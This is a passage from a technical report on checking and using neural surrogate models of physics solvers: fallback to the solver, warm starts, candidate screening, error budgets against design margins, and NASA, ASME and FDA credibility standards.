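That lead may not be real. Lakshmanan and Chopra later retrained their surrogates from three random starting points, and the average AUROC for the gas fell from 0.92–0.98 to 0.72–0.78. The figures for the ball rose, but the mean over the same nine tests was 0.77, equal to the ensemble's. They do not report the other checks for the retrained surrogates, so the ranking among the best three is uncertain, though the saving in training time remains.

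In a wider set of 54 tests that included unfamiliar inputs and shorter times, step-doubling had an AUROC above 0.5 in 53, with a median of 0.76. The exception was the bouncing ball with gravity and bounciness far outside the training range, where the AUROC for 16 frames was 0.44. With so few cases, this is hardly distinguishable from chance. After retraining, the AUROC for 16 frames was 0.59, and the lowest was 0.43, for 32 frames. Lakshmanan and Chopra attribute the errors to miscounting bounces over the whole path. Splitting the time in two does not expose this mistake, because both answers can miscount in the same way.

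Conservation checks had mixed results on the ball. The change in its total energy had a mean AUROC of 0.80 on familiar cases, compared with 0.86 for step-doubling. The change in its momentum scored 0.50, no better than chance. Every bounce reverses part of the momentum, so a large change mostly shows that the ball has hit a wall.

Richardson extrapolation, the traditional way to estimate a solver's error, compares two solver runs with different time steps. On the gas, its AUROC was 0.88 at 2 frames ahead, as good as step-doubling, but fell to between 0.38 and 0.53 from 4 frames onwards. It measures the error from the solver's time steps, which has little to do with how a surrogate misplaces a shock. It also requires running the solver, which a surrogate is meant to avoid.

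Flagging steep gradients gave the least consistent results. It scored between 0.85 and 0.96 on the gas, close to step-doubling, but between 0.32 and 0.53 on the chemical waves. Steepness probably did little to separate good predictions from bad ones on the waves, because the chemical surrogate was almost equally accurate in every case and steep fronts are a normal part of the reaction.

Steepness is also measured on the prediction, not the true field, so the score falls as the surrogate smears a shock more. A surrogate that spreads a shock of height 1 over a width of 0.2 gives a slope of 5, while the same shock spread over 0.01 would have a slope of 100. The ONERA baseline left out the shock at Mach 0.82, so its prediction had no steep gradient there to flag.

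## What should happen to a prediction that is flagged?

Engineers can send a flagged case to the reference solver, start the solver from the surrogate's prediction, or use the surrogate only to choose which cases the solver runs. Sending a quarter of the cases to the solver keeps the overall speed-up below 4, however fast the surrogate is, and leaves the errors the check missed. Starting the solver from the prediction in every case also removes those errors. In an August 2026 study of 16,399 airfoil flows, this cut the median error more than a million-fold and took about a sixth of the usual solver time. Near the onset of flow separation, however, the solver can converge to different flows depending on its starting point.

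### The cost of solver fallback

Solver fallback means running the reference solver from scratch on each flagged case and discarding the prediction. Suppose the surrogate is $S$ times as fast as the solver and the check sends back a share $f$ of the cases. Every case needs a surrogate run, which takes $1/S$ of the time of a solver run, and a share $f$ also needs the solver. The overall speed-up is therefore

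$$\frac{1}{f + 1/S}.$$

If the check sends a quarter of the cases back to the solver ($f = 0.25$), a surrogate 100 times as fast as the solver gives an overall speed-up of 3.85, and one 1,000 times as fast gives 3.98. The speed-up stays below 4 however fast the surrogate is. This limit is 10 if the check sends back a tenth of the cases and 2 if it sends back half. The formula assumes that flagged cases take the solver as long as other cases do. If they take twice as long as the average case, sending back a quarter limits the speed-up to 2.

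Suppose a surrogate makes 1,000 predictions, of which 50 are bad. A check catches 80% of the bad ones and raises a false alarm on 10% of the good ones. It flags 40 bad predictions and 95 good ones, so the solver reruns 135 cases and 10 bad predictions go undetected. If the surrogate is 100 times as fast as the solver, the overall speed-up is 6.9. Halving the false alarm rate would raise it to 10.3, while doubling the surrogate's speed would raise it only to 7.1.

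Engineers can also lower the threshold to catch more of the bad predictions. If catching 47 of the 50 meant flagging 30% of the good ones, the solver would run 332 times and the speed-up would fall to 2.9.

A solver run removes the surrogate's error but not the solver's own, such as the late prediction of stall described earlier.

### Fallback in tests

Lakshmanan and Chopra used step-doubling, which compares one long prediction with two short ones, to choose which cases to send back to the solver. For predictions 64 frames ahead, they sent back the riskiest quarter. The average error fell by 43% to 52% on their three systems (chemical waves, a gas with shocks and a bouncing ball), and the combination was about 3 times as fast as the solver alone. On the same processor, the surrogates alone were 72 times as fast as the solver for the waves and 26 times as fast for the gas. Because the check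 runs the network three times instead of once and a quarter of the cases go to the solver, the formula gives overall speed-ups of 3.4 for the waves and 2.7 for the gas.

Part of that improvement would occur without any check. The solver's result counts as exact, so sending a random quarter of the cases back to the solver would cut the average error by 25%. The table compares random choice with step-doubling, and its ranges cover both familiar and unfamiliar inputs.

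| Share sent back | Error cut, random choice | Error cut, chemical waves | Error cut, gas with shocks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 10% | 20–26% | 33–40% |
| 25% | 25% | 46–53% | 52–63% |
| 50% | 50% | 75–87% | 73–86% |

Step-doubling did better than random choice in all 54 tests, but its advantage was less than 10 percentage points in five tests of the ball on unfamiliar inputs. These were mostly the tests in which step-doubling ranked predictions least accurately.

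The threshold is the score that three quarters of familiar cases stay below. Unfamiliar cases tend to score higher, so a fixed threshold can send back more than a quarter of them. That protects accuracy but slows the process. It also means the 25% baseline for random choice may be too low for unfamiliar inputs.

Lakshmanan and Chopra send whole cases back to the solver, even though the error map shows which cells are doubtful. The solver computes each cell from its neighbours, so running it on only one patch would require values along the patch's edge, which only the surrogate could supply.

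A simulation that advances in time can instead switch between surrogate and solver from step to step. Srikishan, O'Malley and colleagues (2025) built such a scheme, called HyPER, in *Model-Agnostic Knowledge Guided Correction for Improved Neural Surrogate Rollout*. A separate network chooses whether the surrogate or the solver computes each step. It learns by trial and error, from a reward that decreases as the prediction error grows and as the share of solver steps moves away from a target, here 30%.

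In a test on particles drifting in a fluid over 20 steps, HyPER's squared error, summed over the whole run, was 0.164. A network of the same type running alone had an error of 0.312, so HyPER reduced it by 47%. Calling the simulator equally often but at random steps gave 0.186, a 40% reduction. Most of the gain therefore came from using the simulator at all, rather than from choosing when to use it.

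The choice of steps mattered more when conditions changed abruptly. In one test, fluid escaped through the top of the box for a few steps, a situation absent from the surrogate's training data. HyPER's error in this test was 0.527, compared with 0.865 when the simulator steps were chosen at random. HyPER is slower than the surrogate alone, and because it uses the simulator for 30% of the steps, it can be at most 3.3 times as fast as the simulator alone.

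### When fallback makes a simulation slower

Thümmler and Kuroda (2026), in *When a neural surrogate cannot accelerate a solver*, replaced one routine in a simulation of a collapsing star. The routine calculates how neutrinos and matter exchange energy in one grid cell during one time step. It is the program's slowest physics calculation, at about a third of a millisecond per call, but after the star's core rebounds it takes only 16.9% of the running time on the processor that limits the program's speed.

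If a routine takes a share $p$ of the running time and its surrogate is $S$ times as fast, the whole program speeds up by

$$\frac{1}{1-p+p/S}.$$

The routine takes up a fraction $p = 0.169$ of the running time, so even an instantaneous surrogate would make the program only 1.2 times as fast. One of Thümmler and Kuroda's networks was 5.8 times as fast as the routine, but the program ran at about the same speed as before. They had planned for a speed-up of up to 2.7 because they had treated the time per call as if it were a share of the running time.

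The surrogate also made the simulation crash. Its output in one step is its input in the next, so small errors pushed the star into states unlike any in the training data. These states were 73 times as far from the real states as the real states were from one another. Thümmler and Kuroda therefore added a check that measures each cell's distance from the training data and uses the original routine for cells that are too far away.

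Every cell pays for the check, the cells sent back pay for the routine, and the others pay for the network. If the check costs $g$ and the network $r$, both as fractions of the routine's cost, the scheme saves time only when the share sent back is below

$$\frac{1-g-r}{1-r}.$$

With $g = 0.39$ and $r = 0.17$, the limit is 53%. The check typically sent back 96.8% of the cells, and the program ran at 94% to 96% of its original speed. Even a check that took no time would have increased the speed by only 0.2% to 0.3%. Better networks would not have helped much either, since the check sent back 98.1% and 99.7% of the cells for two networks whose survival times differed fourfold. The check was working correctly, because the simulation had left the training data almost everywhere.

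Held-out error was a poor predictor of how long a network would last. Thümmler and Kuroda scored 14 networks on the same held-out data and counted the steps each survived in the running simulation. Networks with larger errors tended to survive longer (rank correlation 0.73), because those trained only on the two densest cells had larger errors and survived longer than those trained across the whole star. After allowing for this grouping, the correlation was −0.04. In one pair of networks, the errors differed by 3%, but one survived 56 steps and the other 397.

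A network that explained 98% of the variance in one key output still made the simulation fail within two steps. The cause was its error in a different output, the change in the matter's energy. That change is exactly zero in 59% of the steps and tiny in the rest, so the network's errors were thousands of times as large as a typical change. The program then turned a 5% error in energy into a hundredfold drop in density. Calculating the energy from the network's other outputs, with the solver's own formula, let the simulation run for 102 steps instead of 2.

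A simulation can also run without crashing and still be inaccurate. One run never crashed, and the original routine handled 99.88% of its cells, but after 6,000 steps the density at the centre was 19.9% too low.

Solver runs on flagged states can serve as new training data, but the results here were mixed. During the early collapse, adding states that the network itself had visited raised survival to 557 of the 53,203 steps that the collapse takes. After the rebound, the same procedure cut average survival from 64 steps to 6.

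The study covers one program on ordinary processors. Its drift problem does not arise for a surrogate that predicts a steady flow in a single step. A wing surrogate also replaces the whole solver run, so no remaining code limits the speedup. Before building a surrogate for one part of a larger simulation, it is still worth measuring how much of the running time that part takes and what share of predictions would be sent back to the original code.

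### Using the prediction as a warm start

In a warm start, the solver begins from the surrogate's predicted field instead of a uniform flow. It then corrects the field until the residual falls below its usual tolerance, so the final accuracy depends on the solver, and the surrogate mainly affects how long the correction takes.

Lei and colleagues combined their airfoil surrogate with Newton's method. Each step approximates the equations by linear ones near the current field and solves those for a correction. Close to the solution, the error $E_k$ after $k$ steps shrinks very quickly:

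$$E_{k+1} \le C E_k^2.$$

Suppose $C$ is 4. If the starting error is 0.1, the limits on the next four errors are 0.04, 0.0064, 0.00016 and 0.0000001. If it is 0.3, the limits grow to 0.36 and then 0.52, and the method may fail. The limits shrink only when the starting error is below 0.25, and a surrogate can provide such a start even when its prediction is too inaccurate to use directly.

The method was tested on 16,399 transonic flows, nearly all around airfoils unlike those in the training data. Correction reduced the median squared error of the field from $2.5\times10^{-5}$ to $9.8\times10^{-12}$. Before correction, 95% of the drag predictions were within 47 counts of the solver's value, and afterwards 95% were within 0.024 counts.

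In 200 matched cases, starting the solver from the surrogate's prediction instead of a uniform flow cut the median time to reach the target residual from 10.1 seconds to 1.8 seconds, a factor of 5.8. Starting from the most similar training solution took 9.2 seconds, so the surrogate did much more than retrieve a similar case. A surrogate trained on about 1,000 simulations, 1% of the data, still cut the time to 2.9 seconds.

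With a limit of 12 seconds per case, 96.75% of the runs reached the target residual and 533 did not. When a run stalled, the program fed the partly corrected field back into the surrogate for a revised prediction and restarted the solver. This happened in 812 cases and raised the share of them that converged from 70.9% to 84.6%. The benchmark includes only flows for which the solver had converged from an ordinary start, so it leaves out flows that are hard to solve even from an ordinary start.

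The method also worked on whole wings, with about 3.5 million cells each. Of 1,085 cases, 1,081 reached a looser target. In 60 cases that converged from both starts, the median time fell from 472 seconds to 89 seconds.

A warm start reduces the time that fallback takes. The table uses the earlier example of 1,000 predictions, 50 of them bad, for a surrogate 100 times as fast as the solver. It assumes that a warm start makes the solver 5 times as fast and that the check takes no time.

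| Use of the 1,000 predictions | Solver runs | Overall speed-up | Bad predictions left |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accept them all | 0 | 100 | 50 |
| Run flagged cases from scratch | 135 | 6.9 | 10 |
| Run flagged cases from a warm start | 135 | 27 | 10 |
| Run every case from a warm start | 1,000 | 4.8 | None, if every run converges to the right flow |

Correcting every prediction is only somewhat slower than running the flagged cases from scratch, and it does not depend on the check. The speed-up of 27 may be too high, because flagged predictions are worse than average and may make worse starting points.

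### Warm starts on aircraft and near flow separation

Zafar and colleagues tested warm starts with a common type of industrial solver, leaving its settings unchanged. They trained a separate network for each of three configurations. They counted a run as converged once its lift, drag and pitching moment (the tendency of the nose to rise or fall) came and stayed within 1% of the values from a long run started from uniform flow. The table shows the results for networks trained on 24 simulations.

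| Configuration | Cases | Reduction in iterations, held-out cases | Runs that did not match the reference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Swept wings, 32 shapes | 96 | 2.8 times | 0 |
| Airliner wing and fuselage | 121 | 2.4 times | 2 |
| Airliner with engine housings | 47 | 3.7 times | 1 |

None of the solver runs that started from the surrogate's predictions diverged. The surrogate's error was about four times as large on new wing shapes as on new flight conditions for a known aircraft, yet the solver sped up by a similar amount in both cases. An inaccurate prediction can therefore still be a useful starting point, which supports using warm starts for flagged cases.

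For the airliner wing and fuselage, starting each run from the nearest of the 24 training solutions made the solver 1.34 times as fast on average as starting from a uniform flow. Starting from the surrogate's prediction made it 2.34 times as fast. With the nearest training solution, 44 of the 95 runs took longer than they would have from a uniform flow, while none did with the surrogate's prediction.

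All three failures occurred near the onset of separation. Two were at Mach 0.81 with a 4° angle of attack and at Mach 0.84 with 2.5°. In both, the solver started from the surrogate's prediction and approached a flow with less lift and a larger separated area where the wing meets the fuselage than in the reference. It did the same when started from the nearest training solution, and training the surrogate on more cases did not help. The gap in lift widened on a finer mesh. In the third failure, the lift stayed close to the reference for a while and then moved away.

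The averaged equations can have more than one steady solution near the onset of separation, which would explain these results. If so, a small residual shows that the solver has found a solution but not which one. Zafar and colleagues recommend trying more than one starting point and watching quantities that respond to separation, such as the pressure where the wing meets the fuselage or the area of reversed flow. They also point out that starting the run from a uniform flow is only a convention. The calculation does not show which of the flows would occur on a real aircraft.

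This complicates fallback, because a good check will flag many cases near a regime boundary. The study had only 3 such failures in 264 cases, but engineers who warm-start only flagged cases would see them more often. Running a flagged case from both a uniform flow and the surrogate's prediction would reveal any disagreement between the two solutions, and would take somewhat more computation than one ordinary solver run.

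The computation saved also has to make up for the computation used to produce the training data. Zafar and colleagues trained two of the networks on coarse meshes and used them to start runs on finer ones. They estimate that the savings matched the computation used for the simulations and training after about 4 fine-mesh runs for the wings and 11 for the wing and fuselage. Over the full sets of cases, total computation fell by a factor of 2.1 to 2.3.

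### Using the surrogate only to choose candidates

In a design search, engineers can use the surrogate to rank candidates and run the solver on the best few, so that they don't choose a design based on the surrogate's predictions alone.

Lei and colleagues did this in a search for an airfoil with low drag at three speeds. The search started with 64 designs and generated 32 new ones in each of 50 rounds. In each round, the surrogate ranked the 32 new designs and the solver evaluated the top 4, using the surrogate's predictions as its starting point. Only designs that the solver had evaluated could become parents of later designs. The solver evaluated $64 + 4\times50 = 264$ designs instead of all 1,664.

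| Search | Time compared with a solver-only search | Drag of the final design compared with correcting every candidate |
|---|---|---|
| Surrogate alone | Not the limiting cost | 14.0 counts higher |
| Solver corrects the top 4 of each 32 | 17.3 times as fast | 2.7 counts higher |
| Solver corrects every candidate | 6.7 times as fast | – |
| Solver only, from a uniform flow | 14.1 hours | 0.3 counts higher |

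The extra 2.7 counts probably arise because the surrogate ranked some good designs fifth or lower, so they were not checked. In the Mars drone task, checking the top 4 gave an average lift-to-drag ratio of 26.8, against 27.9 for correcting every candidate and 28.1 for the solver alone.

*Why and When Neural Networks Improve Local Approximation in Optimization* (Bian and Xie, 2026) compares this role with one in which the network is trusted more, using 117 standard test problems. The problems are mathematical functions, mostly with 16 or fewer variables, not physics simulations. The basic optimiser, which estimates the function's slope from small changes in its inputs, solved 67 problems to high accuracy. It solved 84 when a neural network suggested extra points, which the optimiser accepted only if they lowered the true function's value. It solved 65 when the network's slope replaced the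 measured one.

A wrong suggestion wastes one evaluation, while a wrong slope sends the optimiser in the wrong direction and distorts its later estimates of the function's curvature. The gain also depended on the optimiser, because a surrogate can only add progress that the optimiser was not already making. A stronger optimiser solved 88 problems alone and 86 with the same network attached, and an established software package solved 103.

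### Assisting the solver or working alone

One argument for using surrogates only to assist a solver is that checks miss some errors. In the example with 1,000 predictions, 10 bad ones remain after fallback, and engineers do not know which they are. Correcting every prediction with the solver removes these errors for a modest loss of speed, and engineers can tell from the residual if a run fails to converge.

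Small errors also matter when a design is close to a limit. In the search by Lei and colleagues, the surrogate predicted a pitching moment of −0.0918 for one candidate, just inside the limit of −0.092, but the solver gave −0.0923, which is outside it. The error was about half a percent, far too small for most checks to flag. An optimiser pushes designs towards such limits, so it will produce many such cases.

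The argument for letting a surrogate work alone, with a check, is that it is fast and that early design comparisons can tolerate errors that a final design cannot. Even with a warm start, simulating one wing took 89 seconds on 16 processor cores, so 1,001 wings would take about a day one after another. The hypersonic surrogate described earlier evaluated 1,001 vehicles in about three minutes. The two problems are different, but a gap this large determines whether an engineer can try out ideas interactively. Zafar and colleagues, who argue for the assisting role, accept that surrogate predictions may support early exploration even when they are not reliable enough for loads databases or certification.

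A warm start needs every variable in every cell, including the turbulence variables, so a surrogate that returns only drag or surface pressure cannot provide one. Engineers can still send its flagged cases back to the solver or use the surrogate to rank candidates.

The weak point of the argument from early design is that later solver runs examine only the designs that survive. They will expose a poor design that the surrogate wrongly accepted, but they won't recover a good one that it wrongly rejected, perhaps because it misplaced a shock. The transonic search guided by the surrogate alone ended with more drag for a similar reason. On the Mars task, designs from the surrogate alone passed the solver's test in 4 of 6 searches, compared with 6 of 6 with correction.

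Those searches used the surrogate without checks, so they do not show how well a surrogate with flagging would have done. A distance check would have flagged the Mars cases because of their Reynolds number, but it would have missed the airfoils that the transonic search settled on because they resembled the training data. For that kind of error, sending a small random share of the rejected designs back to the solver would help more than a better flag.

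## How much checking does a design decision need?

A design decision needs enough checking to show that the prediction's error for that design is smaller than the margin, the gap between the predicted value and its limit. This error includes the solver's error as well as the surrogate's. In a November 2026 benchmark of air flows, a surrogate's error was about six times the change from refining the solver's mesh, and it grew several-fold in unfamiliar surroundings. NASA's rules for simulations cover machine-learned surrogates, but the 43 requirements in its standard do not include reporting the error near an abrupt change.

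### From the equations to the surrogate

A surrogate's prediction differs from the real object's behavior for four reasons. The equations simplify the physics, and the solver only approximates their solution. The surrogate doesn't reproduce the solver exactly, even for cases like those in its training data, and its error usually grows for unfamiliar cases. *AeroZoo* measures the last three errors in simulations of low-speed flow, mostly around cars, aircraft and other bodies in eight kinds of enclosure. The table gives velocity errors as a percentage of the speed at which air enters the enclosure.

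| Source of error | Measurement | Size |
|---|---|---|
| Equations | None | Unknown |
| Mesh and averaging | Change when the mesh is 1.5 times finer | 1.4% |
| | Change when the cells at the walls are much thinner | 1.2% |
| | Difference between two halves of the averaging period | 0.34% |
| Surrogate, familiar cases | Error of ISLA, the most accurate network design | 8.2% |
| Surrogate, unseen enclosures or inlet layouts | Error of ISLA on the same test flows, compared with a version trained on such cases | 3.8 to 8.4 times as large |

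For comparison, predicting the undisturbed incoming flow everywhere gives an error of 44%. Refining the mesh once understates the solver's error, which is probably between 2% and 4%. If the errors are independent, they combine as

$$E = \sqrt{E_{\text{mesh}}^2 + E_{\text{surrogate}}^2}.$$

With a mesh error of 4% and a surrogate error of 8.2%, the total error is 9.1%. A perfect mesh would lower it only to 8.2%, while halving the surrogate's error would lower it to 5.7%.

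Unfamiliar shapes did little harm to ISLA's accuracy. For example, its error on computer-aided design parts hardly changed when the training data left them all out. But on unseen enclosures, ISLA was less accurate than assuming undisturbed flow.

Improving the surrogate may gain little when the designs cover a narrow range. For 500 variants of one car, *AeroZoo* estimates that even unlimited training data would lower one network's error by only about 21%, leaving it at less than twice the noise in the training simulations.

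The solver's results can also jump when the mesh changes. In the mesh study, the flow around a sphere never settled on the standard mesh but became steady on the finer one, and the force changed by 19%. For one streamlined body, thinner cells at the wall reduced the share of the surface with smooth, non-turbulent flow from 30% to 11%, and the force changed by 36%. A held-out test cannot reveal such errors because its reference results come from the same kind of mesh as the training data.

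These measurements probably understate the solver's error. The mesh study covered only nine cases and left out the two kinds of enclosure in which the flow was least likely to settle. The benchmark scores surrogates only on the 2,816 of its 3,815 simulations in which the average flow had settled. It also contains no shocks, because the air moves far below the speed of sound.

### A surrogate that matches its solver but not the wind tunnel

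AeroZoo does not measure the error in the equations, but a wind-tunnel comparison from September 2026 suggests where it can appear. The surrogate in *A Data Fusion Framework for Grounding Aerospace Surrogate Model* learned from about 2,300 simulations of an airliner's wing and fuselage at Mach 0.70 and 0.85. It reproduced the solver's lift, drag and pitching moment with an R² above 0.99. The researchers compared its surface pressures with measurements from a wind-tunnel model coated in pressure-sensitive paint.

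At Mach 0.85, the largest differences were near the strongest suction and in the pressure rise behind it, where the predicted shock was in the wrong place. The differences grew towards the wingtip. One likely reason is that the wind-tunnel model bends under load, while the simulations assume a rigid wing. According to published measurements, the model's wingtip rises by about 25 mm and twists nose-down by about 0.5°, which moves the shock forward or removes it. The study does not separate this effect from others, such as turbulence-modelling errors.

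To correct the pressures, the researchers left the surrogate unchanged and trained a small second network on the measurements. They used 14 of the 18 combinations of speed and angle for training, two for choosing settings and the two at 3° for testing. At Mach 0.85 and 3°, the corrected pressures had an R² of 0.952. Interpolating between the neighbouring measurements, after aligning them with the simulation's mesh, gave 0.756. Interpolation did better at the lower speed and at the smaller test angle, probably because the shock moves less with the angle there. The researchers had first used a Gaussian process to smooth noise and fill gaps in the measured pressures, so the reference itself may blur the shock slightly.

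This kind of correction needs measurements of the object. The study had measurements for one wing shape at two speeds, and it is still unknown whether the correction works for other shapes. For a wing that nobody has built, engineers have to allow for the error in the equations when they set the margin.

### A part 5% below its temperature limit

Suppose a metal part must stay below 1,000 K and the surrogate predicts 950 K. The part passes if

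$$950\,(1+e) \le 1000,$$

where $e$ is the largest error by which the prediction could be too low. The decision can therefore tolerate an error of about 5.3%. Held-out tests show errors of up to 1% for most designs but up to 12% near a regime boundary, where the film of cool air that protects the part separates from its surface. The table shows how the verdict depends on the error the engineer applies.

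| Error applied | Highest possible temperature | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Surrogate, ordinary designs: 1% | 960 K | Passes |
| Surrogate, average over all tests: 1.55% | 965 K | Passes |
| Surrogate, near the boundary: 12% | 1,064 K | May fail |
| Surrogate 1% and solver 3% | 988 K | Passes |
| Surrogate 1% and solver 5% | 1,007 K | May fail |

The second row assumes that 5% of the test designs are near the boundary, so the average error is $0.95 \times 1\% + 0.05 \times 12\%$. This is too high for ordinary designs and far too low for those near the boundary. To use the right error for a given design, the engineer needs test cases from near the boundary and a way to tell whether the design is near it too. Without a solver run, a design near the boundary would need a predicted temperature below about 893 K to pass.

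If the solver returns 980 K but may be 3% too low, the true temperature could still be 1,009 K. The engineer would then have to test a real part, improve the simulation or change the design.

A more accurate prediction at the design value does not help if the part crosses the boundary in use. Suppose the cooling film separates when the flow of cooling air falls 1% below its design value, and the flow varies by 2% in service. The part will sometimes run in the hotter regime, so engineers have to check it in that regime as well or move the design away from the boundary.

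The cost of a mistake determines how much checking is worthwhile. If a solver run costs \$500 and redesigning a failed part costs \$200,000, the run pays for itself when it has more than a 0.25% chance of preventing the failure. That chance is likely to be much higher near a regime boundary. In an early comparison of thousands of candidates, accepting a bad design usually wastes only one later solver run, so checking every candidate in advance saves little.

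### What NASA asks for

NASA's *Standard for Models and Simulations* (2024) covers simulations of every kind. NASA wrote the original version partly in response to the investigation into the loss of the space shuttle Columbia. The standard is binding only when a programme or project adopts it, but NASA highly recommends it for simulations that support critical decisions.

The requirements mostly concern what engineers must record and report to decision-makers. A project has to record how critical each use of a simulation is, based on how much the simulation influences the decision and how serious the consequences of a mistake would be. It must also record acceptance criteria, including how closely the simulation has to match reality.

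Engineers must record the domain of validation, the region that encloses all inputs for which results compare well with a trusted reference. If they use the simulation outside this region, they must attach a warning that gives the type and extent of the violation and its likely effect. They must also report the uncertainty as a number or in words, or state clearly that no estimate is available.

Defining a region this way has the same weakness as checking the distance to the training data. In the earlier stall example, the surrogate's lift is within 10% of the true value at both 9° and 13°. An engineer using a 10% acceptance criterion could record the whole range between them as validated, even though it contains the stall, where the error is much larger.

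The standard addresses sharp changes most closely in its score for "results robustness", which runs from 0 to 4. The score rates how thoroughly engineers know which inputs cause large changes in the result when varied slightly. The top score requires them to know the sensitivity to most inputs and to have identified most of the important ones. Sensitivity tests can reveal a regime boundary if the variations are large enough to cross it, but they do not show how accurate the predictions are there.

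In the stall example, a sensitivity study that varied the inputs only in the surrogate, rather than in the solver, would make the design look more robust than it is. The surrogate's lift falls by 0.22 between 10.5° and 11.5°, while the real wing's lift falls by 0.40 at a single angle.

NASA sets no minimum for any of these scores, but it requires engineers to report them and any gap between them and the project's own thresholds. A project can therefore include a limit on the error near a regime boundary in its acceptance criteria.

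The standard also lets engineers validate a simulation against a more detailed one, but only if the more detailed one meets the conditions for the same level. Even a surrogate that matches its solver perfectly can therefore reach level 3 for validation this way only if the solver does too.

### What NASA says about learned surrogates

According to the handbook that accompanies the standard (NASA, 2026), a surrogate trained on simulations shares all their assumptions and limitations and adds its own. Machine-learned surrogates that support critical decisions must go through the same credibility and risk evaluations as other simulations.

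The handbook particularly recommends evidence that there are enough training data to fit every parameter of the network and that the data include abnormal conditions as well as normal ones. It also recommends looking for coincidental patterns and checking whether the data are too clean for the network to cope with noisy real inputs. Showing that there are enough data is hard for neural networks, which often have far more parameters than training simulations, although each simulation may supply many thousands of values.

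NASA also warns that a machine-learned surrogate can overfit the validation data, and advises engineers not to use some of that data for tuning. Engineers should set the acceptance criteria before testing, so that neither the results nor a shortage of time or money influences what counts as good enough.

Some of this advice applies directly to local errors. The handbook distinguishes agreement at a single point from agreement over a range of inputs. Its example is a simulation that matches the measurements over most of the range but drifts away from them at one end, where the handbook recommends caution. It also lists transitions between operating conditions among the situations to test. An engineer who follows this advice would test a wing near stall, but the handbook does not specify how many tests to run there or how to find the transition.

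### Standards for medical devices and machine learning

The engineering society ASME publishes a family of standards on the credibility of simulations, for use in design and in regulators' decisions (overview in ASME, 2026). V&V 40, the one for medical devices, borrows several ideas from NASA's standard. Under V&V 40, a simulation needs more evidence when it has more influence on a decision and when a wrong decision would do more harm.

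ASME's *An Example of Assessing Computational Model Credibility* (2026) applies V&V 40 to the tibial tray, the part of a knee implant that sits on the shin bone. Engineers use a simulation to find the tray size most likely to fail, then put that size through a physical fatigue test. A surrogate that only chooses which candidates the solver runs plays a similar role. The physical test limits the harm from an inaccurate stress prediction, but not from choosing the wrong size. If two sizes fail in different ways, a simulation that misses one of those ways could lead engineers to test the safer tray.

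The US Food and Drug Administration's 2023 guidance on simulations of medical devices covers models built on physical laws but not purely data-driven ones. A learned surrogate of a physics solver doesn't fit clearly into either category.

Work on rules specifically for machine-learned models is under way, and ASME has a subcommittee on the subject. Its chair, Joshua Kaizer of the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission, has reviewed more than 30 analyses of the credibility of reactor-safety simulations. He presents a framework for judging machine-learned models in *Credibility Assessment Framework for Machine Learned Models, Revisited*.

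Commercial aircraft makers can also reduce the risk from a flawed simulation through many hours of flight testing, according to NASA. Spacecraft are often one of a kind and get few such tests, so NASA relies more heavily on simulations.

### A traffic light for bearings

Industrial engineers have to present these checks to colleagues who are not machine learning specialists. SmartSE's *Simulation Credibility Assessment* (2025), an industry white paper, proposes a single qualitative credibility level that simulation engineers can report to product managers.

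*Building reliable and trustworthy surrogate models* (Penk, 2025) describes a more automated approach at Schaeffler, a German bearing maker. The company trains small networks to replace its own bearing simulation, predicting quantities such as friction from seven inputs, including forces and speed. Customers can use the networks without access to the simulation, and engineers can build them into simulations of whole machines. A typical training set of 5,000 simulations is sparse, equivalent to a grid with only about 3.4 values of each input.

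The surrogate comes with a "traffic light" that applies two checks to each new input:

1. The first check compares the input with the earlier simulations. It flags inputs that are far from all of them, or closer to runs that failed to converge than to runs that succeeded. Inputs that correlate strongly with the output count for more in the distance.
2. If the input passes, a second network predicts whether the surrogate's error will exceed a threshold that the user has chosen.

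The weighting in the first check avoids false alarms from inputs that hardly matter. But an input that matters only near a regime boundary may correlate weakly with the output overall, so the check would largely ignore it. The second check is an error predictor that Penk trains on the original data set, labelled with the surrogate's errors. If the surrogate was trained on these same simulations, its errors on them will tend to be smaller than on new inputs.

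Penk rejected ensembles because they did not work on noise-free data, which deterministic simulations produce. This fits the earlier examples of networks that agree on a wrong answer, although ensembles caught most of the worst errors in the chemistry study.

To evaluate the traffic light, Penk left the flagged cases out of the average error, as if the simulation had handled them. The checks detected unreliable regions. The possible speed-up depends on the threshold, which Penk sets at the 25% quantile of the training errors. Taken literally, that threshold marks three-quarters of the training cases as unreliable, and sending that share back to the simulation would limit the speed-up to a factor of 1.33. If Penk means the worst quarter, the limit is a factor of 4.

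An engineer could choose the threshold to suit the decision. With a threshold of about 5%, the second network would predict whether the surrogate's error could change the verdict on the part that runs 5% below its temperature limit, provided that the network's training cases include some near the boundary. A part with a 1% margin would need a different threshold and a newly trained second network.
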